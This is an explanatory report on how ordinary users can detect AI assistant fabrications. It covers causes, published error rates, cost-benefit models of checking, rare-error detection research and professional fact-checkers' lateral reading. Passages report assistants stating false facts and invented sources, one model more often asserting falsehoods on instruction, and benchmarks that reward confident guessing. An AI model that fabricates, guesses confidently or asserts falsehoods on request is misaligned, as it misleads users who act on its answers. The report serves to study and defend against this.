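# Which Checking Habits Help Ordinary Users Catch AI Fabrications

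## What an AI fabrication is and how checking is measured

An AI fabrication is content that an AI assistant presents as fact although it is false or has no basis, such as a court case that never took place, a quotation nobody spoke, or a deadline that is off by a month. Most researchers and companies call it a hallucination. The assistants covered here are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites an Ipsos survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. People tend to ask about things they do not already know, so they can seldom tell whether an answer is true just by reading it. They have to check, which here means taking any step after reading an answer to find out whether it is true.

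### Why a language model produces fluent falsehoods

A language model, the program behind an assistant, produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next, based on the words so far and statistical patterns in a very large body of training text. This step doesn't check whether the sentence is true. When the training text repeats a fact thousands of times, the likely next words are usually true anyway. But the model also learns the form that statements take, and it can follow that form even when the fact itself is rare in the training text. It can, for example, produce a plausible surname, year, journal and volume number in the right order for an article that doesn't exist.

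Training can make this worse. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed the tests developers use to judge their models, most of which reward accuracy alone. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to such tests will guess. OpenAI proposed penalising confident errors and giving credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" still earns nothing, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

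Many assistants can now search the web before they answer, which improves accuracy but also introduces new errors. Shao opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Fabrication is also more likely when a prompt is vague, contradictory or based on a mistake. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card (the document in which a laboratory publishes its tests of a model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and reports that the model rejected false premises 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the user's error presumably carried over into the answer.

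### Four kinds of fabrication

Different fabrications need different checks. In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks an assistant how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The law in the tenant's city allows 30 days, but the assistant says 60 and cites a tenant guide from the city's housing office.

Perhaps no such guide exists. An invented source is the easiest fabrication to expose, because a search for the title usually shows whether it exists, even if the user knows nothing about housing law. How often AI invents sources depends heavily on the subject. Shao mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions were about settled science.

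Alternatively, the guide exists but gives a different limit, 30 days. The link works and the title is correct, so a glance at the assistant's list of sources falsely reassures the tenant. The tenant can find the error only by opening the guide and reading the relevant sentence. Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of mistake when it misled a customer about bereavement fares. Its answer linked to the airline's own page on the subject, which gave the correct policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024.

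The assistant may also give the 60 days without citing a source, so the tenant must look for the rule elsewhere.

An answer can be true but leave out something vital. For example, the assistant may correctly give 30 days but omit that the period starts only when the tenant supplies a forwarding address in writing. This is not strictly a fabrication, since every word is accurate. It belongs with the others because the tenant can lose just as much by it, and because a check that only looks for the sentence will confirm it. The tenant has to read the source text around the claim to find the missing condition.

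### How often assistants fabricate now

There is no single fabrication rate, because published figures count different things. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, on prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access looked for mistakes. The news site Aigazine reported two results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025): 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These figures are compatible because an answer makes several claims. If each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven or eight claims has roughly a 6% chance of containing a false one. Someone who plans to act on a whole answer needs the per-response figure.

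OpenAI used a harder test for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI counts how often the new model's response contains any error, and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. If the model replaces one wrong date with another, only the first count includes it. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates don't represent everyday use, because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. The set also leaves out fabrications that nobody caught, an important limit for the study of checking, because it includes a conversation only if a user noticed something wrong.

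Another number from the same launch is easier to quote but probably measures something else. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for Astra against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omits even the number of test items. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 4.2% in a table of alignment results, and the accompanying text describes a threefold drop in misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. A drop from 12.2% to 4.2% would fit that description. If the text does refer to this figure, then the figure covers errors such as an assistant claiming to have a tool that it lacks, and does not show how accurate the assistant is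 about deposits or drug doses.

A model's error rate also depends on how "unsure" answers are counted. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test of factual knowledge and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, the model was wrong 27% of the time when it gave a definite answer. Both 12.1% and 27% are fair descriptions of the same performance. New models also don't always improve in every respect. Anthropic described its June 2026 model, Sonnet 5, as markedly better on hallucination than the previous version. In September, however, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods.

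Tests by outsiders come closer to what ordinary users encounter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays NPR's account of a study that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI products in October 2026. Of the answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of those, 5.9% of all the logistics answers, contained errors that the researchers thought could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates varied widely among the products. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

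Chatbots have a mixed record on news and propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published corrections.

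Judging by GPT-5.2, a strong assistant seems to get something important wrong in about one in 17 everyday answers, and newer models probably do so less often. For local rules that can change, such as voting deadlines, a better estimate is one in seven, though the rate varies greatly between assistants.

### The checks

Six ways of testing an answer recur in the research. Applied to the claim that the landlord has 60 days, they look like this:

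| Check | What the tenant does |
|---|---|
| Judging by plausibility | Considers whether 60 days sounds right, and stops there |
| Same-model check | Asks the same assistant whether it is sure, or asks it for evidence |
| Second-model check | Puts the question to another company's assistant and compares the answers |
| Source check | Opens the tenant guide that the assistant cited and looks for the 60 days |
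| Independent search | Enters the city's name and "deposit return deadline" in a search engine, without using the assistant's links |
| Lateral reading | Looks up what courts and tenants' groups publish about the deadline, and who is behind the guide |

Judging an answer by its plausibility takes almost no effort, but it depends on knowledge the tenant lacks. Asking the same assistant again, or a different one, produces more AI text but no outside evidence, unless the assistant searches the web or the tenant follows its links. If the answer changes, that is at least a warning. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark of AI trustworthiness, is named for this kind of inconsistency. A repeated answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because any gap in the training data that caused an error the first time is still there.

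A source check works well against invented and misdescribed sources. It can't test a claim that has no source, and it fails when the source itself is unreliable. The page behind Google's answer about the bees, for example, made the same claim as the answer. Lateral reading, a method researchers took from professional fact-checkers, is meant for unreliable sources. Users look up who made the page and what others say about the matter. This also gives them the best chance of finding a missing condition, such as the forwarding address.

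Searching independently of AI has become harder because a search engine may put an AI summary at the top of its results. A user who reads only that summary has unknowingly made a second-model check, using the kind of system that performed worse than the chatbots in Huo's test.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Checking only helps if people do it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on what people do when an AI system gives them a wrong answer during a task. The review appeared in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, according to Analysis Group (2026), the consulting firm where O'Laughlin works. It covers assistants that answer on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's service chatbot, but most of the studies it draws on are from related settings such as AI search and quizzes.

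Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with at least one other source. It has two layers, attempting the check and finding the error, because a user can do the first without the second. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides. A tenant may doubt the 60-day figure but act on it anyway for lack of time. Another may open the guide, misread it and become more confident. A third may distrust all chatbots and ignore the answer without having found anything wrong with it.

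Most experiments record only the last step. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but six examine verification, two examine scepticism, and none examines all three. Suppose that 100 tenants receive the false answer, and a new warning on the screen raises the number who refuse to act on the answer from 10 to 30. The extra 20 may have opened the guide and read the true limit. Or they may have become warier without checking anything, in which case they would have rejected a correct answer just as readily and still do not know when the deposit is due. Counting refusals does not distinguish these outcomes, even though the second is hardly a success.

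The opposite mistake is to measure people's attitudes and assume that their behaviour follows. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods on their reasoning. If the experimenters had asked only about trust, the message would have looked effective. User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, since people can enjoy a tool that leads them to worse decisions.

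Each of these failures also needs a different remedy. Users who never suspect an error need something to prompt them, those who suspect one but do not look need an easier way to check, and those who look and miss it need skill or a clearer source. Blanchard and colleagues think that source citations may mainly encourage people to attempt a check, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail may help the check succeed. No study in their review tested that comparison. None varied the subject matter within one design either, so it is still unclear whether people scrutinise a medical answer more closely than a trivial one.

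### Measures of success

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A false alarm means judging a true statement to be false, so it differs from underreliance in being a belief rather than an action. Discernment is how well someone tells true from false, as distinct from how trusting or suspicious they are overall. One simple way to calculate it is to subtract the share of right answers a user rejects from the share of wrong answers they reject.

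The table shows these measures for 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. The users act on their judgements, so the false alarms are also the cases of underreliance.

| User | Wrong answers accepted (of 20): overreliance | Right answers rejected (of 80): underreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
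| Rejects half at random | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Discriminates | 5 | 4 | 91 | 0.70 |

The discriminating user rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers (75%) and 4 of the 80 right ones (5%), a difference of 0.70. The user who rejects everything has no overreliance but does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If a warning turned people who accept everything into people who reject half of all answers at random, it would cut overreliance by half. A paper could truthfully report that reduction even though nobody had become better at spotting fabrications.

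Some psychologists make the same separation with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people distinguish signal from noise. Its measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong answers rejected, *F* is the share of right answers rejected, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The discriminating user scores about 2.3, and the random rejecter scores zero. A separate measure, response bias, is how readily a person rejects answers, right or wrong. In Blanchard and colleagues' table, only one study, by Pak and colleagues, has these two measures as its outcome.

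The number of correct decisions is a misleading score by itself, because it depends on how often the assistant errs. If the same 20 wrong answers were spread over 400 answers instead of 100, the error rate would be 5%, close to the per-response figure for GPT-5.2. With unchanged skill, the discriminating user would still catch 15 of the 20 wrong answers but would now reject 19 of the 380 right ones, deciding correctly in 376 cases, or 94%. The user who accepts everything would decide correctly in 95%. The discriminating user's discernment would still be 0.70, but more than half of the answers they rejected would be right. Whether 15 catches are worth 19 false alarms depends on the stakes. A needless second look at the deposit rule takes the tenant a few minutes, while believing the 60 days can mean waiting a month for money that was already due.

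## The theory of when a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and most answers are right, so checking everything would waste effort. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how well the check works.

### A rule for one check

Let *p* be the chance that an answer contains a material error, meaning one that would change what the user does, and *L* the loss if the user acts on that error. The check takes time and effort worth *c* and finds an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. It also leads the user to reject a share *f* of right answers, with a loss of *g* each time.

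A user who accepts every answer loses *pL* on average. A user who checks always pays *c*, loses *L* if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, and loses *g* if the answer is right and the user rejects it. Checking is the cheaper course when

*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fg*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides gives the rule:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *g*

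The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of checking, false alarms included.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *d* is 60%, *c* is £0.50, *f* is 10% and *g* is £5. The check then costs an average of £0.50 + 0.95 × 0.10 × £5, or about £0.98, almost half of which comes from false alarms. If a wrong answer would cost a tenant £200 of a deposit, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.60 × £200 = £6.00, so it is worth making. If only £5 is at stake, it prevents an average loss of £0.15 and is not worth making. The check breaks even when £32.50 is at stake.

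With the same figures, 1,000 answers divide as follows:

| | Passes the check | Fails the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Of the 875 answers that pass, 20 are still wrong. That is about 2.3%, roughly half the error rate before the check. Of the 125 answers that fail, 95 are right, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not proof of a fabrication.

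The rule assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss. A tenant who learns that 60 days is wrong but never finds the true limit may still claim too late. *L* should then include only the part of the loss that finding the error prevents.

Skill matters as much as the stakes. Someone who catches only 5% of errors would prevent an average loss of £0.50 on the £200 question, which is less than the check costs, so they would be right to skip it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model of people at work. In the model, a worker chooses how many tasks to hand to an AI system and how hard to check the results, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer additional errors than the last. Workers who are poor at checking rationally check less and delegate more. At certain thresholds in the model, a tiny difference in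 checking ability moves a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task.

The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who does the checking. If an error costs a firm £200 but costs the employee who passed it on only £5, the same check is worth £6.00 to the firm and £0.15 to the employee. Huang and colleagues show that this kind of mismatch can make a worker less valuable to an employer after AI arrives, even when the AI raises the worker's basic success rate.

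Some evidence suggests that people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people accepted fewer wrong AI predictions when a correct result earned a larger bonus, and more when the explanation was harder to understand. The tasks were mazes and the AI was simulated, so the result supports the general theory more than any particular figure. Users of current chatbots report this reasoning less consistently. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check, and in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants described checking according to the likely consequences.

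### Why a second check must be able to fail differently

Two checks are much better than one if they are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. The second then misses 40% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If both have the same fault, the second misses exactly the errors that the first missed, and the pair still misses 40% even though the user has spent time on both.

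Checks can share a fault, most obviously when a user asks the same assistant twice. Three websites that copied the same outdated guide count as one source. A tenant who misunderstands a legal term will probably misread it on every page. Adding checks of the same type does not fix a blind spot they share. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions. The missing forwarding address in the tenant's answer is also an omission.

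Even an independent second check is worth less than the first, because fewer errors remain. In the example, an answer that has passed the first check has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, so a second check with the same costs is worth doing only if more than about £72 is at stake. The second check also adds false alarms, so a user who rejects any answer that fails either check will reject 19% of right answers instead of 10%.

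### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on visual search suggests that *d*, which we have so far treated as fixed, falls as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

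Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a very large shift in response bias (standardised difference 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other objects, called sensitivity in signal detection theory, hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in response bias, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

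A stricter standard for rejecting answers makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. With a neutral standard, a user with a sensitivity of 2.3, like the discriminating user in the earlier table, misses 12.5% of wrong answers and rejects 12.5% of right ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, that makes 125 mistakes per 1,000 answers. The standard that minimises the number of mistakes is far stricter, missing 55% of wrong answers but rejecting fewer than 1% of right ones, for a total of about 35 mistakes. But if a miss costs £200 and a false alarm £5, the 35 mistakes cost about £5,600 and the 125 mistakes only about £1,800. Becoming stricter therefore does harm when people respond to how rare wrong answers are and not to the cost of missing them.

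Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, a reader who means to be careful can still miss a rare error.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

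Adding judges can cause more errors to be missed if the majority decides. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a study in which the typical person missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate. If three independent judges each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%, while looking again whenever any judge objects would miss only about 22%. Someone who compares several assistants should therefore follow up on a single dissenting answer, even when the others agree.

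Becoming less watchful as an assistant improves makes checking less valuable, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of better answers. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the user goes from catching 60% of errors to 40%, and from rejecting 10% of right answers to 5%. Missed errors fall from 20 to 6 per 1,000 answers, so the user is better off. But the net gain from checking a £200 answer drops from about £5 to about 5p. Many checks that were worthwhile with the older assistant would no longer be, and users would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

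Employers face a related problem. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. If a firm pays a bonus for every correct result, and we ignore false alarms, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by *p* · *d*. The bonus must therefore be at least *c*/(*p* · *d*) to make checking worthwhile. In the example, this minimum rises from about £17 to £125 per answer, and the firm pays it mostly for answers that were right anyway. The paradox is a theoretical result, but it suggests that telling staff to check everything will not work for long.

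### Does the effect carry over to reading?

A luggage screener who looks in the right place can see a weapon, but a false deadline in an AI answer looks exactly like a true one. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reviews earlier experiments which found that errors of meaning are harder to spot than spelling mistakes, because the reader has to combine information from several words or sentences. A well-made fabrication may not contradict anything in the text. The visual research therefore applies best when a reader is deciding whether an answer looks suspicious or scanning an opened source for a contradiction.

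Two tests with text found the same pattern as the visual studies. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate, but that rate meant only three attacks per person, and the participants were just 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* is closer to the problem of fabrications. Its participants judged headlines in news feeds that were mostly true or mostly false, and they made more and faster errors on the rarer type, so people used to accurate headlines let more false ones through. They were judging by plausibility, though, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with a source open in front of them.

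Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and people began to see the rare category more often. Users of assistants seldom learn whether each answer was right, which should weaken the effect. But they don't notice most of the fabrications they accept, so errors seem rarer to them than they are.

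Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people work with a coding agent whose output was correct, contained a hidden defect or failed visibly. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, but readily spotted the visible failures. The study tested code rather than prose, but a fabrication resembles a hidden defect in that nothing on the screen signals it. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person said an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

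The evidence that readers overlook rare falsehoods is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured how much detection falls when an assistant's error rate drops from, say, 5% to 1%.

### Who checks, and when

Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed, compares people looking for information with animals looking for food, since both try to get the most value for the least effort. *Information Farming* (2026) describes the theory's three parts. Scent is the set of cues, such as a title, that suggest a source will be useful. Patches are places where information is concentrated, and diet concerns which kinds of information are worth pursuing.

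For a tenant, an AI answer is a rich patch because it gives a clear deadline within seconds. Opening the housing office's guide takes several minutes and usually just confirms the answer. The theory would predict few checks, mostly when a link looks relevant and leads straight to the right passage. It would also predict that some people give up on an assistant altogether once checking takes too much effort. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), an exploratory study of blind people seeking technical help, found that participants did this when fabricated steps and contradictory answers required too much checking. The study used the theory to interpret their behavior, but didn't test it against a rival explanation.

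Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental habits that protect people from being misinformed by others. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that whether it is worth monitoring other people's competence depends on how much effort this takes and how reliable it is, and that deception is the bigger danger because a speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. Vigilance aimed at deception may leave people poorly prepared for AI fabrications. The tenant can ask what a landlord stands to gain from claiming 60 days, but asking about motives won't reveal that an assistant simply got the number wrong. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) notes that readers tend to mistake fluency for competence, and recommends scrutinizing claims in proportion to how unreliable they are likely to be. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who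 distrust human sources may shift their trust to AI because it seems neutral.

This approach predicts that people check more after encountering falsehoods, and there is good experimental evidence that children do. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd had children judge ten statements about animals, which were all true for some children and partly false for others. The children were then told that all aliens called "zorpies" have three eyes under their glasses, and could look under up to 20 pairs before deciding whether this was true. Those who had heard false statements checked 6.63 aliens on average, compared with 2.17 for the others. In a second experiment, children checked more when a larger share of the statements had been false. But these children could recognise most of the falsehoods, and each check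 took only a tap. An unnoticed fabrication doesn't warn users to check more, and even makes the assistant seem more reliable.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that adults' existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether they checked, and those with more trust checked less. This fits the cost-benefit rule if users act on the error rate they expect, which may be far from the true one. But doubt doesn't always lead to checking. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google, and three participants mentioned in their reflections that they intended to verify, but none of the three described doing so.

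### What people learn from checking

Checks may also have a long-term benefit that the rule leaves out. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people who check claims for themselves become better at judging new claims without AI. In this theory, checking means testing whether evidence supports a claim. For example, a user might ask whether a trial of a sports drink that involved only trained athletes supports a claim about people who rarely exercise. Someone who copies the assistant's verdict may get the right answer without asking that question.

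The theory makes the decision to check depend on how reliable the assistant seems. If someone hears that the assistant is right with probability *ρ*₀, gives that statement the weight of *κ* observed verdicts, and then sees *m* of *n* verdicts turn out right, the perceived reliability is

(*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

Suppose the stated reliability is 90% and *κ* is 10. After 20 correct verdicts, perceived reliability rises to 29/30, or about 97%, and the urge to check weakens. The urge is also weaker when a check takes more effort, and stronger when people trust their own judgement.

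Each time users check an answer, they reinforce the rule they applied, while reading an explanation without checking it reinforces the rule much less. This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which people may learn less from practising with an assistant that is always right than with one they know to be fallible. Just telling users that the assistant sometimes errs should improve their later judgement if they can copy its verdict, but should make no difference if the task already forces them to examine the evidence.

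Trattner collected no data and tested none of these predictions. In simulations, forcing a check improved unaided accuracy 90 days later by a median of 5.8 percentage points, and telling people the error rate improved it by 2.4 points, but both figures follow from the model's assumptions. A 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which Trattner cites, gives some reason to doubt the second effect. In it, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. A rival explanation is that doubt makes people study the evidence more deeply. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need about 530 people per condition to rule out a difference of two points.

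The theory also covers only practice in which users get a correct explanation from another source after every claim. That is realistic in a course but rare in everyday use. A tenant who accepts the 60-day figure may never find out that the limit was 30.

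## How professional fact-checkers read and what carries over to AI answers

Much of today's advice on checking AI answers comes from a small study of how people judge websites, done five years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people think aloud while examining live web pages. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and teaching posts, and 25 were first-year Stanford students. The historians judge documents professionally, but mostly on paper, while the fact-checkers do so on screen.

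### The three tasks

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the largest professional body in its field, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

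Another task used minimumwage.com, which carried an article warning that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site's "About" page describes its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, as a nonprofit research organisation. Neither organisation's website discloses that both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not found the institute that someone else was paying for the site, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Six historians and four-fifths of the students needed this hint.

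In the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal costs of nine California pupils who sued over teachers' job protection. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
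| Average time to find the firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Quality of the lawsuit answer (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The times for finding the firm leave out everyone who failed, so they understate the fact-checkers' lead. All ten fact-checkers found it, compared with six of the ten historians, but that difference could still be luck. If the two groups were equally able, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The graded answers are stronger evidence. Before the hint, fact-checkers averaged 3.3 out of 4 on this task, historians 1.3 and students 0.5.

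The lawsuit task is the closest of the three to checking an AI answer, because participants had to find one fact rather than judge a website. The fact-checkers were the slowest group on this task, but their answers were better supported. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site run by a teachers' union and accepted it. A fact-checker took 50 seconds, then confirmed the name in the *Washington Post*. A correct name from a single questionable source earned only one point, so the students' low average doesn't mean they usually got the name wrong.

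### Leaving, waiting and ignoring

The fact-checkers judged an unfamiliar site by leaving it to see what other sources said about it, a habit Wineburg and McGrew named lateral reading. They left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 for the historians who left and 100 for the students who did. Two historians and nine students never left. One fact-checker looked at the page for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read on Wikipedia why it had split from the Academy. When he returned, he recognised that the article's advice against singling out any group referred to pupils such as gay children.

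Most historians and students read down the page instead, and its logo, .org address and scientific layout reassured them. Seven of the ten historians commented on the list of references, which they took as a sign of quality. Even people trained to question documents made this mistake, and a neat row of links in an AI answer can mislead users in the same way.

Fact-checkers also practised click restraint, which means scanning the search results before choosing one. In the lawsuit task, one fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the addresses and snippets on the results page. She skipped the first three results, all connected to Welch's organisation, and opened three news reports and a Wikipedia article.

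Once on a page, she ignored most of it. She used Wikipedia's contents menu to reach the section on the parties to the case, and the browser's find function to look for Welch's name in the *Post* article. Breakstone, in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, calls this habit critical ignoring. One historian instead spent nearly three minutes on a court document that never mentioned the funder, and ran out of time without finding him.

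The study shows what skilled people do, but not whether novices who copy them will succeed. One of its cases suggests that opening a new tab to investigate a site isn't enough on its own. A historian did this for minimumwage.com, but she split the name into separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. After one more failed search, she went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers knew how to phrase a search, how sites manipulate their ranking and which publications had a good record. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so the skill isn't unique to one profession, but only trials that teach it to beginners can show how well it transfers.

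### Testing the SIFT steps on an AI answer

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned similar habits into a routine that students could remember. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) sets out four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. He designed them for web pages and social media posts, and some work better than others on AI answers.

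"Stop" means pausing before reading to ask whether you know the source and its reputation, and pausing again later if the search has drifted from its purpose. People who use the same assistant every day will always recognise the source, so the question no longer prompts them to check. Waiting for something to sound wrong is no better. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, criticise a professor's advice to doubt whatever "sounds fishy", because students are the least able to tell. A more useful question is which part of the response it is crucial to get right. *Critiquing Your Response when Learning with AI*, from Learning Development & Success, a student support service at Western University in Canada, has students ask this. The question directs them to check the claim that would do the most harm if it were false.

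Investigating the source is the step that carries over least well to AI answers. On a website, a reader can learn in a minute who is speaking and what they want. An AI answer has no author in this sense. The user can look up the company that made the assistant, or the date its training data ends, as the Western University handout suggests. The date helps with recent events, but neither fact helps the user tell which sentences are true and which are invented. Someone who discovers the public relations firm behind minimumwage.com has reason to distrust the whole site, but an AI answer may contain seven sound claims and one fabrication, so the user has to check individual claims.

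This makes checking slower. If each claim took as long as the fact-checkers needed to name the lawsuit's funder, an answer with eight claims would take 17 minutes. Few people will spend that long on an everyday question, so it matters which claim they choose to check. Investigating the source becomes useful again when the assistant cites a web page, because that page has an owner. A link to minimumwage.com deserves the same suspicion whether it comes from a search engine or a chatbot.

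Finding better coverage carries over to AI answers almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on knowing the author. Caulfield's example is a report from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" that koalas have just become extinct. He advises readers to forget about the foundation and look for the best reporting on koalas. With an AI answer, the user does this by searching independently. They need click restraint right away, because the first thing on the results page may be another AI summary.

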